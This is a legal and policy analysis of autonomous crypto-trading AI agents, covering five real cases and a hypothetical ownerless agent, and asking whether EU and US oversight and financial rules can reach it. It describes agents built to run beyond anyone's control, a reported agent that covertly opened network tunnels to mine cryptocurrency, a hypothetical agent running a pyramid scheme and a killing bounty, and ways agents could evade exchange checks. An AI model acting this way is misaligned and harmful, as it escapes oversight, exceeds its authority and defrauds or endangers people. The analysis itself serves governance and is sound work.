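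Reports differ on the value of the transferred tokens. SolanaFloor puts it at about $441,000 at the time of the transfer, as does OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). ForkLog and Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, put it at about $250,000. The reports agree on the approximate number of tokens, so the difference is in the price used.

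If the holding was 5% of the supply, all LOBSTAR was worth $5 million by the lower figure and about $8.8 million by the higher one. That total value reached roughly $13 million within 24 hours. The reports probably used prices from different moments in a steep rise, though only one figure can be correct for the moment of the transfer.

The recipient reportedly got only about $40,000, between 9% and 16% of the tokens' reported value. He sold everything within about 15 minutes, and there were not enough buyers to take so many tokens at the quoted price. After the price rose further, the same tokens were nominally worth almost $550,000. The loss is most usefully described as about 53 million tokens, which someone selling in a hurry could turn into $40,000. The $1 million that made Truth Terminal famous may likewise be more than a quick sale would have raised.

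Accounts of the cause differ as well. According to the OECD's AI-generated summary, the agent misinterpreted the request. SolanaFloor reports Pash's explanation that a name that was too long had crashed the agent's session before it could save its working memory. By this account, when Pash restarted the agent, it still had its personality and long-term notes but had lost track of the large stock of LOBSTAR it owned. It bought a small number of tokens to give away, then checked its balance and found 52 million. It treated these as the tokens it had just bought and sent them all.

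Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the publicity was valuable. Trading fees helped push the agent's wallet above $300,000 by the end of that weekend, far more than the original $50,000. Pash had an interest in denying a stunt, but his explanation is detailed and fits a common weakness of agents, which can lose track of anything that isn't written down. He also admitted that his oversight had cost money.

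Nobody had to approve the payment, so the claim of autonomy is justified here, unlike in Truth Terminal's case. But Pash had built the agent, chosen its tools and restarted it after the crash. He could have left it switched off, or required his own approval for any payment above $1,000, which would have included this one. The agent kept running afterwards and paid people about $500 in tokens for tasks such as writing poems or visiting landmarks.

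### Who was in control?

The table compares the five cases. Its last column gives each agent's latest recorded position, which for some agents dates from well before late 2026.

| | Launcher | Who could make payments | What was gained or lost | Who could stop it | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth Terminal** | Andy Ayrey | Ayrey, and later a foundation | Gifts of $50,000 in bitcoin and over $1 million in tokens; later buyers were exposed to a crash | Ayrey | Foundation set up to manage its assets |
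| **Spore.fun** | Marvin Tong and Phala | Each agent, using keys in an enclave | Large gains for some buyers, unmeasured losses for others | The developers, with a kill switch | Original agent alive and 13 descendants dead, May 2025 |
| **Luna** | Virtuals Protocol | Luna, through the company's software | Tips for followers; buyers bore the risk of the token | Virtuals, unless it had locked itself out | Virtuals still dominant among listed agent tokens, May 2026 |
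| **AIXBT** | A developer known as rxbt | The agent, and anyone with access to its dashboard | 55.5 ether stolen | rxbt | Moved to new servers with new keys, March 2025 |
| **Lobstar Wilde** | Nik Pash | The agent, without approval | About 53 million tokens sent by mistake; the recipient got about $40,000 | Pash | Over $300,000 in its wallet, February 2026 |

None of these agents is a confirmed case of an incapacitation gap, and only AIXBT, whose developer is pseudonymous, comes close to an accountability gap. X could also have suspended any of the five accounts, which would probably have cut off most of that agent's income.

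Human control did not reliably protect the money. Because Ayrey controlled the wallet, Truth Terminal could not make the kind of mistake that Lobstar Wilde made, but AIXBT lost its ether because someone broke into its control panel. A launcher who seals the keys in an enclave and keeps no control panel would prevent that kind of theft, but would also be unable to correct a mistake.

Someone who controls an agent may also be unable to undo what it has done. Pash could have turned Lobstar Wilde off at any moment, but he could not take back the tokens it had sent, because a blockchain transfer is final unless the recipient returns the tokens or their issuer has kept a power to intervene.

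The agents' operators in these cases were comparatively easy to find. The people who stayed hidden were mostly outsiders making money around the agents. An unknown person created the GOAT token, strangers created LOBSTAR, and anonymous snipers exploited Spore.fun's agents.

Five famous cases are a poor sample, however. *Toward Web 4.0* cites a survey by Ante of 306 projects that classed 44% of the agents as driven by memes and market sentiment, and 13% as focused on trading and analytics. The famous agents drew attention partly because their creators promoted them and gave interviews. A launcher who wanted to stay hidden would do neither, and the agent might pass for another anonymous account promoting a memecoin. In 2026, no confirmed case has come to light of a token-trading agent whose launcher investigators looked for and never found, but such an agent could exist without anyone having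 looked for its launcher.

Research by Mafrur, cited in the same survey, gives another reason to doubt that many of these projects are beyond control. He concluded that most AI tokens offer an "illusion of decentralized AI" because people use them mainly for speculation and most of the computing happens off the blockchain, on machines that somebody runs.

The sample agent is invented but still realistic, because its main features have already appeared separately. Spore.fun's agents kept their keys in enclaves, Lobstar Wilde made payments that nobody approved, and someone launched GOAT anonymously. The sample agent would also be better funded than any of the five, since it holds ether and a stablecoin, which are far easier to sell than 53 million LOBSTAR.

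## What do human oversight laws require when there is no provider or deployer?

The EU AI Act does not require human oversight of an agent like the sample agent, even if its launcher comes forward. The Act's oversight duties apply only to listed "high-risk" uses, which do not include promoting a token. For agents with a listed use, the duties belong to a provider and a deployer, so they lapse in practice when nobody can find either. Authorities have some powers that don't depend on finding anyone, but these are better suited to cutting off an agent's audience than to stopping the agent.

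### Does the Act cover the sample agent?

The sample agent easily counts as an AI system. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence their surroundings. It does not require the system to have an owner.

Whether the Act applies also depends on geography, and its geographic rules list the people covered rather than the systems. The list in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes providers who place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, wherever the providers are based; deployers located in the EU; and providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. Suppose the launcher and the rented computers are all outside the EU. The rule on output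 might still cover the launcher if people in the EU bought the token because of the agent's posts, but it is unclear whether reading a post counts as using an output.

The launcher is the obvious candidate for provider because they assembled the agent and put it into service. The definition of a provider, which Germany's Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, refers to someone acting under their own name or trademark. Using a pseudonym probably makes no difference, since it would be odd if a false name were enough to escape the definition. The launcher also remains the provider after vanishing, because the definition depends on something they have already done.

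A deployer, by contrast, is someone who uses the system under their authority. Nobody now has authority over the sample agent, so its launcher may have stopped being a deployer by giving up control. The owner of the rented machine supplies computing but does not use the agent, and neither do people who merely hold its token. The agent cannot be its own deployer, because the definition covers only people, companies, public authorities and other bodies.

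If the person who launched the agent were found, they might invoke the personal-use exemption described in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, but that would be hard to argue for an agent with $1 million and a token on sale to the public.

### Is it high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must check under EU product law, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its intended use falls within one of eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including education, employment, essential services and policing. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives as examples systems that assess whether someone can get a medical treatment, a job or a loan to buy an apartment. An agent that promotes a token and manages its own wallet is not high-risk in either way.

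For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it runs and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend its use if it presents a risk.

An agent built so that nobody can override it would clearly breach Article 14 if it were high-risk. The sample agent is not high-risk, so the Act allowed its launcher to build it that way. If the launcher reappeared with a working off switch, Article 26 would not require them to use it. This lack of oversight duties is separate from the accountability and incapacitation gaps, because it would exist even if the launcher were known and fully in control.

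### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to anyone. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
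|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation (Article 5) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that make general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including Articles 14, 25 and 26 |
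| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Agents launched before the high-risk rules start may never be subject to them. Under the Omnibus, the rules will apply to an existing system only if its design changes significantly after the starting date, with an exception for systems meant for public authorities. According to the preamble, if one unit was lawfully in service before that date, later units of the same type are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. An abandoned agent that assessed loan applications might therefore stay exempt because nobody would redesign it, and so might its identical copies. If the agent significantly rewrote itself, the exemption could end, but the new duties would fall on an operator nobody could find.

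### Can someone else become the provider?

Article 25 can make another person the provider of a high-risk system. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, this happens when someone puts their own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Article 25 does not give the sample agent a new provider while the agent only promotes a token.

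If somebody adapted the agent to assess loan applications, that person would become the provider. But if the agent took up this high-risk work on its own, there would be no obvious new provider under the Act. Its launcher never intended it to do this work, and Article 25 refers to changes made by distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties, not by the system itself.

Under the Omnibus, when someone else becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that role for that specific system but must still give the new provider technical documentation, technical access, and an explanation of known limitations and failures. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. If whoever launched the agent has vanished, the new provider would receive nothing from them whether or not the duty applies.

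This could discourage people from taking over abandoned agents. Someone who substantially rebuilt a high-risk agent to make it safer could acquire all of a provider's duties without having the documents needed to fulfil them.

### Open-source exemptions and model makers

An agent released under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the EU AI Act unless it is high-risk or falls under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited" because it does not cover systems that interact directly with people. An agent that answers questions about its token on social media could not rely on the exemption. Open weights alone don't qualify an agent either, because a model that anyone can download can still have a licence that restricts its use.

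The model's developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. These normally include keeping technical documentation and giving information to people who build on the model. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists exemptions that free many open-source developers from this paperwork and from having to appoint a representative in the EU. inno³ points out that these exempt developers must still comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data.

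The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure, and track and report serious incidents. If an agent built on such a model caused a serious incident, the developer might have to report it. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This could end downloads from the developer's own website, but the copy in the sample agent's enclave would keep working.

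For high-risk systems, the Act also requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical help the suppliers will give the provider. The Omnibus keeps an exemption for open-source tools and components but does not extend it to general-purpose models. The written agreement requirement seems hard to apply when a pseudonymous launcher downloads the model, because the model's developer may not know that the agent exists, let alone have a contract with the person who built it.

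### The duties that do fit the sample agent

Article 50 fits the sample agent better than the high-risk rules do. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator AKOS, states that the recent postponement, which ended on 2 December 2026, covered only the marking of content.

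The provider's duties under Article 50 concern how the system is designed, so an agent can keep meeting them after its launcher has gone. If the launcher programmed it to introduce itself as an AI, it will probably continue to do so. Otherwise, nobody has both the duty and the ability to correct this. Even if the agent tells buyers that it is an AI, its claims about the token may still be false.

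The false claims might breach Article 5, which bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Somebody who lost their savings because of the agent's claims could argue that the ban applies. But ordinary false advertising may not impair people's judgement enough to count, and it is unclear whose purpose matters when nobody directs the agent. Financial rules may be a more direct way to deal with false claims about a token.

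If the ban applies, it applies now, including to agents launched earlier. It covers putting a prohibited system into service and using one, so the launcher could be in breach, but fining the launcher would not stop the agent.

### What can an authority do if no operator answers?

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which can take unlawful or dangerous products off the market. Most of their powers come from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*. *Article 74* of the EU AI Act extends that regulation to all AI systems the Act covers, not only high-risk ones.

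A national authority would be responsible for the sample agent. The Commission's AI Office deals mainly with systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and with systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate one of those systems, but under the Omnibus it must name the provider or deployer in its request.

The authority would first order the operator to correct the problem. Before issuing the order, it must normally give the operator at least 10 working days to respond, but in an urgent case it can act at once and hear the operator afterwards. If the operator does nothing or the risk persists, Regulation 2019/1020 requires the authority to ensure that the product is withdrawn or recalled, or that its supply is banned or restricted.

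artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines the recall of an AI system to include taking it out of service or disabling its use, as well as returning it. A recall order might not stop the sample agent, however. The definition covers systems that someone has made available to deployers, and the launcher may never have supplied the agent to anyone. The authority would also need a person who could carry out the order, because the legal power to disable an agent does not provide access to the enclave where it runs.

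The authority can investigate in some ways without the launcher's help. It can obtain samples of a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and for an AI system it can do this remotely. An official could therefore pose as a buyer and record what the agent promises. Several of the authority's other investigative powers, such as demanding documents or finding out who owns a website, are orders to an economic operator, and in this case the authority cannot find that operator.

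### Restricting access to an online interface

If a product presents a serious risk and no other effective means can eliminate it, the authority can require that content about the product be removed from an online interface or that visitors be warned. If nobody complies, it can require internet service companies to restrict access to the interface and ask other third parties to help. This is the regulation's most useful power against an ownerless agent, because the companies that carry it out need no connection to whoever launched the agent.

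It may not cover the sample agent, though. Regulation 2019/1020 defines an online interface as software that an economic operator, or someone on its behalf, runs to give people access to the operator's products. A website where people can talk to the agent might qualify if a court accepted that the site still runs on behalf of the vanished launcher. A page that only sells the token is less likely to qualify, because the product under the AI Act is the agent, not the token.

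The authority would also have to show a serious risk. The regulation's definition of risk includes harm to consumers, but the AI Act's procedure for dangerous systems focuses on health, safety and fundamental rights. Losses on a memecoin do not fit easily into any of these categories. The authority could much more easily show a serious risk from an agent that gave people dangerous medical advice.

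Even a successful order would only restrict access to the agent's website or account, and the agent would keep running. At worst, the sample agent would lose its income, but its savings could cover its costs for years.

Switching off the rented machine would be more effective. If the machine is in another EU country, the authority can ask its counterpart there to take enforcement measures, although the counterpart may refuse, for example if the request contains too little information. But the machine's owner is not clearly an economic operator under the AI Act, so it is doubtful that this regulation lets either authority order a shutdown. A court order against the owner or the stablecoin's issuer might achieve more.

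EU law has a stronger rule for some other products. Under Article 4 of Regulation 2019/1020, companies can sell toys, machinery and certain other goods only if an operator based in the EU takes responsibility for them. That operator's name and address must appear on the product, its packaging or an accompanying document. Article 4 does not cover AI systems as such. Adding them would make an anonymous launch unlawful from the start, but it would not help an authority find someone who ignored the rule.

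### Who must obey other oversight rules?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The law imposes no general duty to shut a model down, and the financial losses the sample agent caused would not trigger this kind of report.

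An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The duty would have covered only models and modified versions that the developer controlled, so it would not have required anyone to stop a downloaded copy on a stranger's machine.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, addresses agents more directly than the EU AI Act. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can do, keep people accountable for them, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. A launcher who followed this advice would not have built the sample agent. But the framework is voluntary and written for organisations that deploy agents, so it is least likely to influence a launcher who intends to disappear.

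### The four presuppositions

Hu and Rong name the four conditions introduced earlier for governing by telling someone what to do: identifiability, detectability, jurisdiction and responsiveness. Nobody knows who launched the sample agent, so it fails on identifiability, and jurisdiction is uncertain. Even if someone found the launcher, the agent would fail on responsiveness, because nothing the launcher did would change it.

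Detectability is less of a problem than Hu and Rong suggest. They argue that enclaves undermine it by hiding the agent's workings. This makes it hard to learn why the agent did something, or whether its design meets a technical standard. But the agent's posts and blockchain payments are public, so an official can check, without seeing inside the enclave, whether it discloses that it is an AI.

The main reply to their argument is that most agents still depend on identifiable companies, as the five token-trading agents depended on X. Hu and Rong partly accept this. They write that authorities can still address the builders of the underlying infrastructure, such as enclave manufacturers and blockchain developers, and that dealing with this smaller group is more manageable than pursuing absent or anonymous launchers.

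The reply is right about the facts, but the AI Act mostly places duties on companies that could not stop the agent. The model's developer has duties under the Act but cannot control the agent's copy of the model. The machine's owner and the stablecoin's issuer have some control, but the Act does not require them to use it. Identifying these companies helps only if another law lets an authority give them orders.

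The table shows how the main duties apply to the sample agent as of December 2026. A duty "lapses" here if nobody is left to carry it out, even if the launcher is still legally in breach.

| Duty | Who must obey | Lapses or survives? | Effect on the sample agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it (Article 14) | Provider of a high-risk system, from December 2027 at the earliest | Lapses | None, since the agent is not high-risk |
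| Assign people to oversee it, and suspend its use if it presents a risk (Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system, from December 2027 at the earliest | Lapses | None, for the same reason |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Provider | Lapses, unless the launcher built it in | The agent may keep disclosing this automatically |
| Avoid harmful manipulation (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | The ban survives, but nobody is left to correct the agent | Possible breach by the launcher |
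| Follow copyright rules and publish a training summary | Model's developer | Survives | None on the running copy |
| Restrict access to an online interface | Internet service companies, on an authority's order | Survives | Could cut off buyers, if the legal tests are met |
| Report critical safety incidents (California) | Developers of the largest models | Survives | None, since financial losses do not qualify |
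| Keep people accountable and require approval for risky actions (Singapore) | Organisations that deploy agents, voluntarily | Lapses | None |

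## Do financial rules reach an agent that trades for itself?

Financial rules reach an ownerless agent much less effectively than they reach the exchanges and payment companies it uses. Most licensing rules apply to businesses that serve customers, and an agent trading its own money has no customers. Bans on fraud and market manipulation also cover people who trade for themselves, but an authority needs a person to charge and often has to prove what that person intended.

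### The harms that Marino and Juels expect

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that agents with crypto could cause kinds of harm that agents with ordinary money could not. In their main example, someone tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can remove the contract, so it may keep attracting victims after the agent stops running. If the agent is still running, it can spend the proceeds on other harmful projects.

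In the example, the agent then bets on a prediction market that certain politicians will die, and publishes a second contract offering a bounty for killing them. The killer doesn't need to trust the employer or know that it is an AI, because the contract pays automatically.

Marino and Juels call the three resulting problems autonomy (the agent is hard to stop), anonymity (it is hard to trace) and automaticity (it can easily recruit helpers and suppliers). They attribute these problems to four features of blockchains. They also acknowledge most of the weaknesses in the table's last column.

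| Feature | How it helps a harmful agent | Where it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Sovereignty** | No bank stands between payer and recipient, so nobody can block a payment | Exchanges that turn crypto into ordinary money, and stablecoins that an issuer can freeze |
| **Immutability** | Nobody can reverse a payment or delete a contract | Contracts with a built-in "escape hatch", and the rare rollback of a whole blockchain, which has happened at least once on Ethereum |
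| **Pseudonymity** | Addresses carry no names, and observers may not know whether a human or an agent is trading | The public record of payments, and exchanges that check identity |
| **Trustless transactions** | Criminals can work for an agent they have no reason to trust | The contract needs a reliable way to confirm that the work was done |

The incidents reported so far are much milder than the example. Besides Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer and the theft from AIXBT, Marino and Juels cite an agent under development at Alibaba that opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. That agent sought money, but it did not defraud or hire anyone.

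Critics might say that these are familiar crypto crimes, committed by agents instead of people. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate at a much larger scale than people, make mistakes, and pursue intermediate goals that nobody chose. The critics seem right about the pyramid scheme itself, since people already run such schemes through smart contracts, including Forsage, which took in more than $300 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not delete Forsage's contract, but in 2022 it charged 11 founders and promoters, whereas there might be nobody to charge if an ownerless agent ran the scheme.

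### Licences are for businesses with customers

Financial regulators usually find a responsible person by requiring intermediaries to register. In the US derivatives markets, for example, firms that take customers' orders and money must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and so must many people who advise customers or manage pooled funds. A registered firm has named managers, keeps records and can lose its licence.

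The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) similarly requires companies that exchange, hold or manage crypto for clients to have authorisation, a registered office in an EU country and at least one director who lives in the EU. An agent could not meet these conditions without people behind it.

But the sample agent doesn't need this authorisation to trade its own $1 million, because it has no clients. A human investor in the same position wouldn't need it either. Part of the apparent gap in the law for ownerless agents is therefore a freedom that the law gives to private investors.

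There are exceptions for some traders who could disrupt a market. EU securities law requires authorisation for firms that use high-frequency algorithms to trade on their own account, and firms that trade algorithmically must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. This requirement is similar to the off switch that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems. The securities rules apply to trading in shares, bonds, derivatives and other financial instruments, which do not include most memecoins.

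The sample agent faces more legal risk from promoting a token than from trading. Under MiCA, anyone who offers an ordinary crypto-asset to the public must generally be a legal person, such as a company, and must publish a document describing the asset unless an exemption applies. A pseudonymous individual selling a token to the public in the EU could be in breach from the first day. If a stranger issued the token and the agent only praised it, these requirements would apply to the stranger.

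US securities law may give the 3,000 token holders less protection. SEC staff took the view in February 2025 that typical memecoins are not securities, so issuers need not register them and federal securities law does not protect buyers. The staff added that other laws against fraud could still apply.

### Identity checks at the edges

Money-transmission rules also apply only to those acting for somebody else. In the US, a business that accepts money or crypto from one person and passes it to another must register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. It must also run an anti-money-laundering programme, appoint someone to manage it and report suspicious transactions. FinCEN said in 2019 that people who use their own wallets to buy things for themselves are not money transmitters. By that reasoning, the sample agent can pay for its computing without becoming a money transmitter.

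If the sample agent started moving other people's money for a fee, this would probably count as money transmission. FinCEN applies its rules to software that accepts and transmits value, whether or not it runs for profit. Someone would still have to register, appoint the compliance officer and sign the reports, but nobody controls the agent.

The rules have more effect on companies the agent deals with. An exchange that follows them will ask who its customer is before it turns the agent's ether into dollars. In the EU, exchanges must also collect information about the sender and recipient of each crypto transfer. For transfers above €1,000 between a customer's account and a private wallet, they must check whether the customer controls that wallet. These records could help an investigator identify a person who sent the agent money from an exchange. A payment from one private wallet to another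 involves no exchange, so nobody has to make these checks.

Marino and Juels describe several ways around such controls. An agent can use exchanges that check identity poorly or operate from countries with little regulation. It can also use stablecoins with lax checks, or mixers, which obscure where money came from. As more suppliers accept stablecoins directly, the agent may not need an exchange, though it would then depend more on the stablecoin's issuer.

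Most of the safeguards that Marino and Juels propose would need the launcher's cooperation. They suggest testing agents for a tendency to create scam contracts, capping what agents can spend, requiring a human's signature on payments, and building off switches into the contracts that agents deploy. A launcher who wants nobody to control the agent will skip these. Two other proposals would work without the launcher. Exchanges and wallet companies could look for payment patterns typical of agents, and platforms that can already restrict funds could demand evidence that a human approved unusual transfers. An agent might get past that second check by deceiving a person or paying one to approve the transfer.

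### Whose intention counts?

Fraud and manipulation rules apply even to traders without customers, so they seem a better fit for the sample agent. The CFTC can pursue fraud in sales of commodities, and US courts have treated cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin as commodities. The CFTC's main anti-fraud rule covers intentional or reckless deception. The older offence of price manipulation is harder to prove, because the CFTC must show that the accused specifically intended to create an artificial price. The offence of "spoofing" requires placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone can accept it.

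Courts have judged automated trading by the intention of the human who commissioned the program. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, used software that placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. The software had no intentions of its own and did what he had asked for. At his trial in 2015, the programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to "pump" the market. The jury convicted him, and an appeal court upheld the verdict in 2017.

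In the pyramid example, the operator wanted a larger crypto balance but didn't ask for fraud; the agent chose that method. A prosecutor could easily find the operator and still struggle to prove intentional fraud, so the problem of intent can arise even without an accountability gap. Recklessness would be easier to argue, especially if the operator knew the agent had deceived people before.

For the sample agent, evidence of intent depends largely on what its launcher told it to do. If the launcher published the source code so that outsiders could check the enclave, that code might include the agent's instructions. An instruction to say whatever would raise the token's price would be strong evidence of intent, while a harmless instruction, such as "build a community", would provide little.

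The agent's written reasoning could also be evidence. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a model might write that a false rumour would attract more buyers. A note like that from a human trader could be enough to show intent. But the model's note would be evidence about the agent, which a court cannot convict under these rules, and not necessarily about the person who launched it. The note may also not accurately reflect why the model acted, and the sample agent's reasoning is sealed in an enclave.

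EU law relies less on intent. MiCA prohibits behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a crypto-asset, unless there is a legitimate reason. A person who spreads false information breaks the rules if they ought to have known it was false. Under MiCA, it is also manipulation to buy a crypto-asset, promote it in the media without disclosing the conflict of interest, and then profit from the effect on its price. A regulator could find that the sample agent's posts misled the market without deciding whether the agent meant them to.

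These prohibitions apply to persons, so the regulator would still need someone to sanction. They also cover only crypto-assets that a trading platform has admitted to trading or that someone has asked it to admit, so a memecoin traded only through smart contracts may fall outside them.

If a regulated platform does list the token, it has its own duties. Companies that professionally arrange or carry out crypto trades must have systems to detect market abuse and must report reasonable suspicions to the authorities, even if they cannot tell whether the suspicious trader is a human or an agent.

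### The exclusion for fully decentralised services

MiCA's preamble excludes crypto-asset services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". Under the preamble, a partly decentralised service remains covered, and a person can be responsible for a service they control indirectly. The operative articles do not define full decentralisation.

Regulators expect few services to qualify. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, said in 2021 that arrangements described as decentralised often include a person with control or sufficient influence. It advised governments to ignore the label and look for that person. The International Organization of Securities Commissions gave similar advice in 2023. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, has called the exact scope of the exclusion uncertain and favours judging each system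 by its features. Such scepticism is sensible. Spore.fun's agents, for example, were supposedly independent but had a kill switch.

The exclusion makes no difference to the sample agent while it trades only for itself, because it is not providing a service. A company that invested the token holders' money for them would need authorisation to manage portfolios. If the agent began doing this, its launcher might claim the exclusion on the ground that no person or company stands between the token holders and their investments. A regulator could reply that the agent is itself an intermediary, since it holds their money and decides what to buy.

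The regulator has the better argument, because customers would depend on the agent's choices much as they depend on a fund manager's. But winning would achieve little, because although the service would be unlawful without authorisation, nobody could apply for authorisation or carry out an order to close the service.

A related passage in the preamble leaves crypto-assets with no identifiable issuer outside the rules on public offers, though companies that provide services involving those assets still have to comply. This makes sense for bitcoin, which no company issues, but it is less clear how it applies to a token whose issuer is hiding. A broad reading would reward people for concealing their names, so the passage is probably better read as excluding only tokens that have no issuer at all.

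### The CFTC's questions about agents

Michael Selig, the CFTC's chair, raised some of these problems in a speech on 28 October 2026, which Targeted News Service carried as *Remarks at Frontier Forum on Super Intelligence*. His example, as described in EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), was a refrigerator that stakes ether, locking up the coins to help run the Ethereum network in return for rewards, and puts the rewards towards groceries. Selig asked whether the developer of such an agent should have to register, who is responsible for what the agent does, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades.

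Selig acknowledged that the current framework assumes regulators can identify each market participant and its role. Agents complicate this because they can hold assets and trade on users' behalf. He also saw benefits, since agents could give small traders and businesses risk-management tools like those of large institutions. But he warned that agents might make unexpected choices as markets shift, that agents built on similar models might all trade the same way, and that their speed could make markets harder to supervise.

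All of this concerns agents that trade for someone. The refrigerator belongs to a household, and asking who the customer is assumes that there is one. The forum's agenda had the same focus. Its second panel was to discuss whether and how the CFTC's framework applies when agents transact for market participants, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). The agenda did not propose a new rule.

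Selig's question about developers is the most relevant of his questions to the sample agent. If developers had to register, there would be a named person to question even when an agent had no user. Registration could narrow the accountability gap for agents built by established companies, but not the incapacitation gap.

The CFTC may soon have a chance to address this. Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026) reports that in August Selig said he would direct staff to propose crypto market rules under the agency's existing powers if Congress did not advance the CLARITY Act, a bill to create a federal framework for digital assets. Congress did not pass crypto legislation before the November elections, and Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports that he was pressing ahead with rules. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded'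 Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach to agents that would take account of the risks, and asked the industry for its views. Companies that offer agents to customers have an obvious reason to respond, but an ownerless agent has no company to speak for it, so the replies could easily omit its problems.

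## Can the person behind an anonymous agent be found and brought to court?

Investigators have a good chance of finding the person behind an anonymous agent if that person ever paid a company or opened an account under their real name. Courts will let a lawsuit begin before anyone knows the defendant's name, but the plaintiff has to identify somebody eventually. In August 2026 a US appeals court took the view that when an AI agent gets into a computer system, federal hacking law treats a person, not the agent, as having accessed it. Techdirt points out that it is difficult to work out which person.

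### Which records could lead to the launcher?

The orders in this table are the usual ones in the United States. Other countries have their own equivalents.

| Record | What it may reveal | Usual legal order | Where the trail may end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blockchain payments** | The wallet that first funded the agent | None, because the ledger is public | A mixer, or a private wallet with no name attached |
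| **Exchange accounts** | Name, identity documents, bank details | Subpoena or court order | A false identity, or an exchange abroad that ignores the order |
| **Model company** | Name, email address, payments, prompts | Subpoena or court order for account details; warrant for prompts | An agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model |
| **Computing company** | Bills, log-in times, network addresses | Subpoena or court order; warrant for stored files | Payment from a nameless wallet, or deleted logs |
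| **Code host, domain registrar or social network** | Email address, phone number, log-in records | Subpoena or court order; warrant for private messages | A disposable email address |

The blockchain trail is the only one that anyone can follow without permission. An investigator starts at the agent's wallet and works back to the payment that first funded it. If that payment came from an exchange, the exchange's identity checks may supply a name. Investigators can also trace where the money went after it left the wallet. LCX, a crypto company in Liechtenstein that lost about $8 million to a hacker in January 2022, reported that the suspected thief had sent 500 ether to a fully verified account at the exchange Coinbase. A verified account gives investigators a name, though its owner is not necessarily the thief.

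A model company may hold more personal information than an exchange, including everything the launcher typed. OpenAI (2025) requires US authorities to produce at least a subpoena or court order for account details, and a warrant or its equivalent for content such as prompts. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 government requests for account details and disclosed data in response to 146. It received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62. Requests rose to 620 for account details and 146 for content in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Private litigants can also serve subpoenas, but where the law allows, OpenAI notifies the user before disclosing anything.

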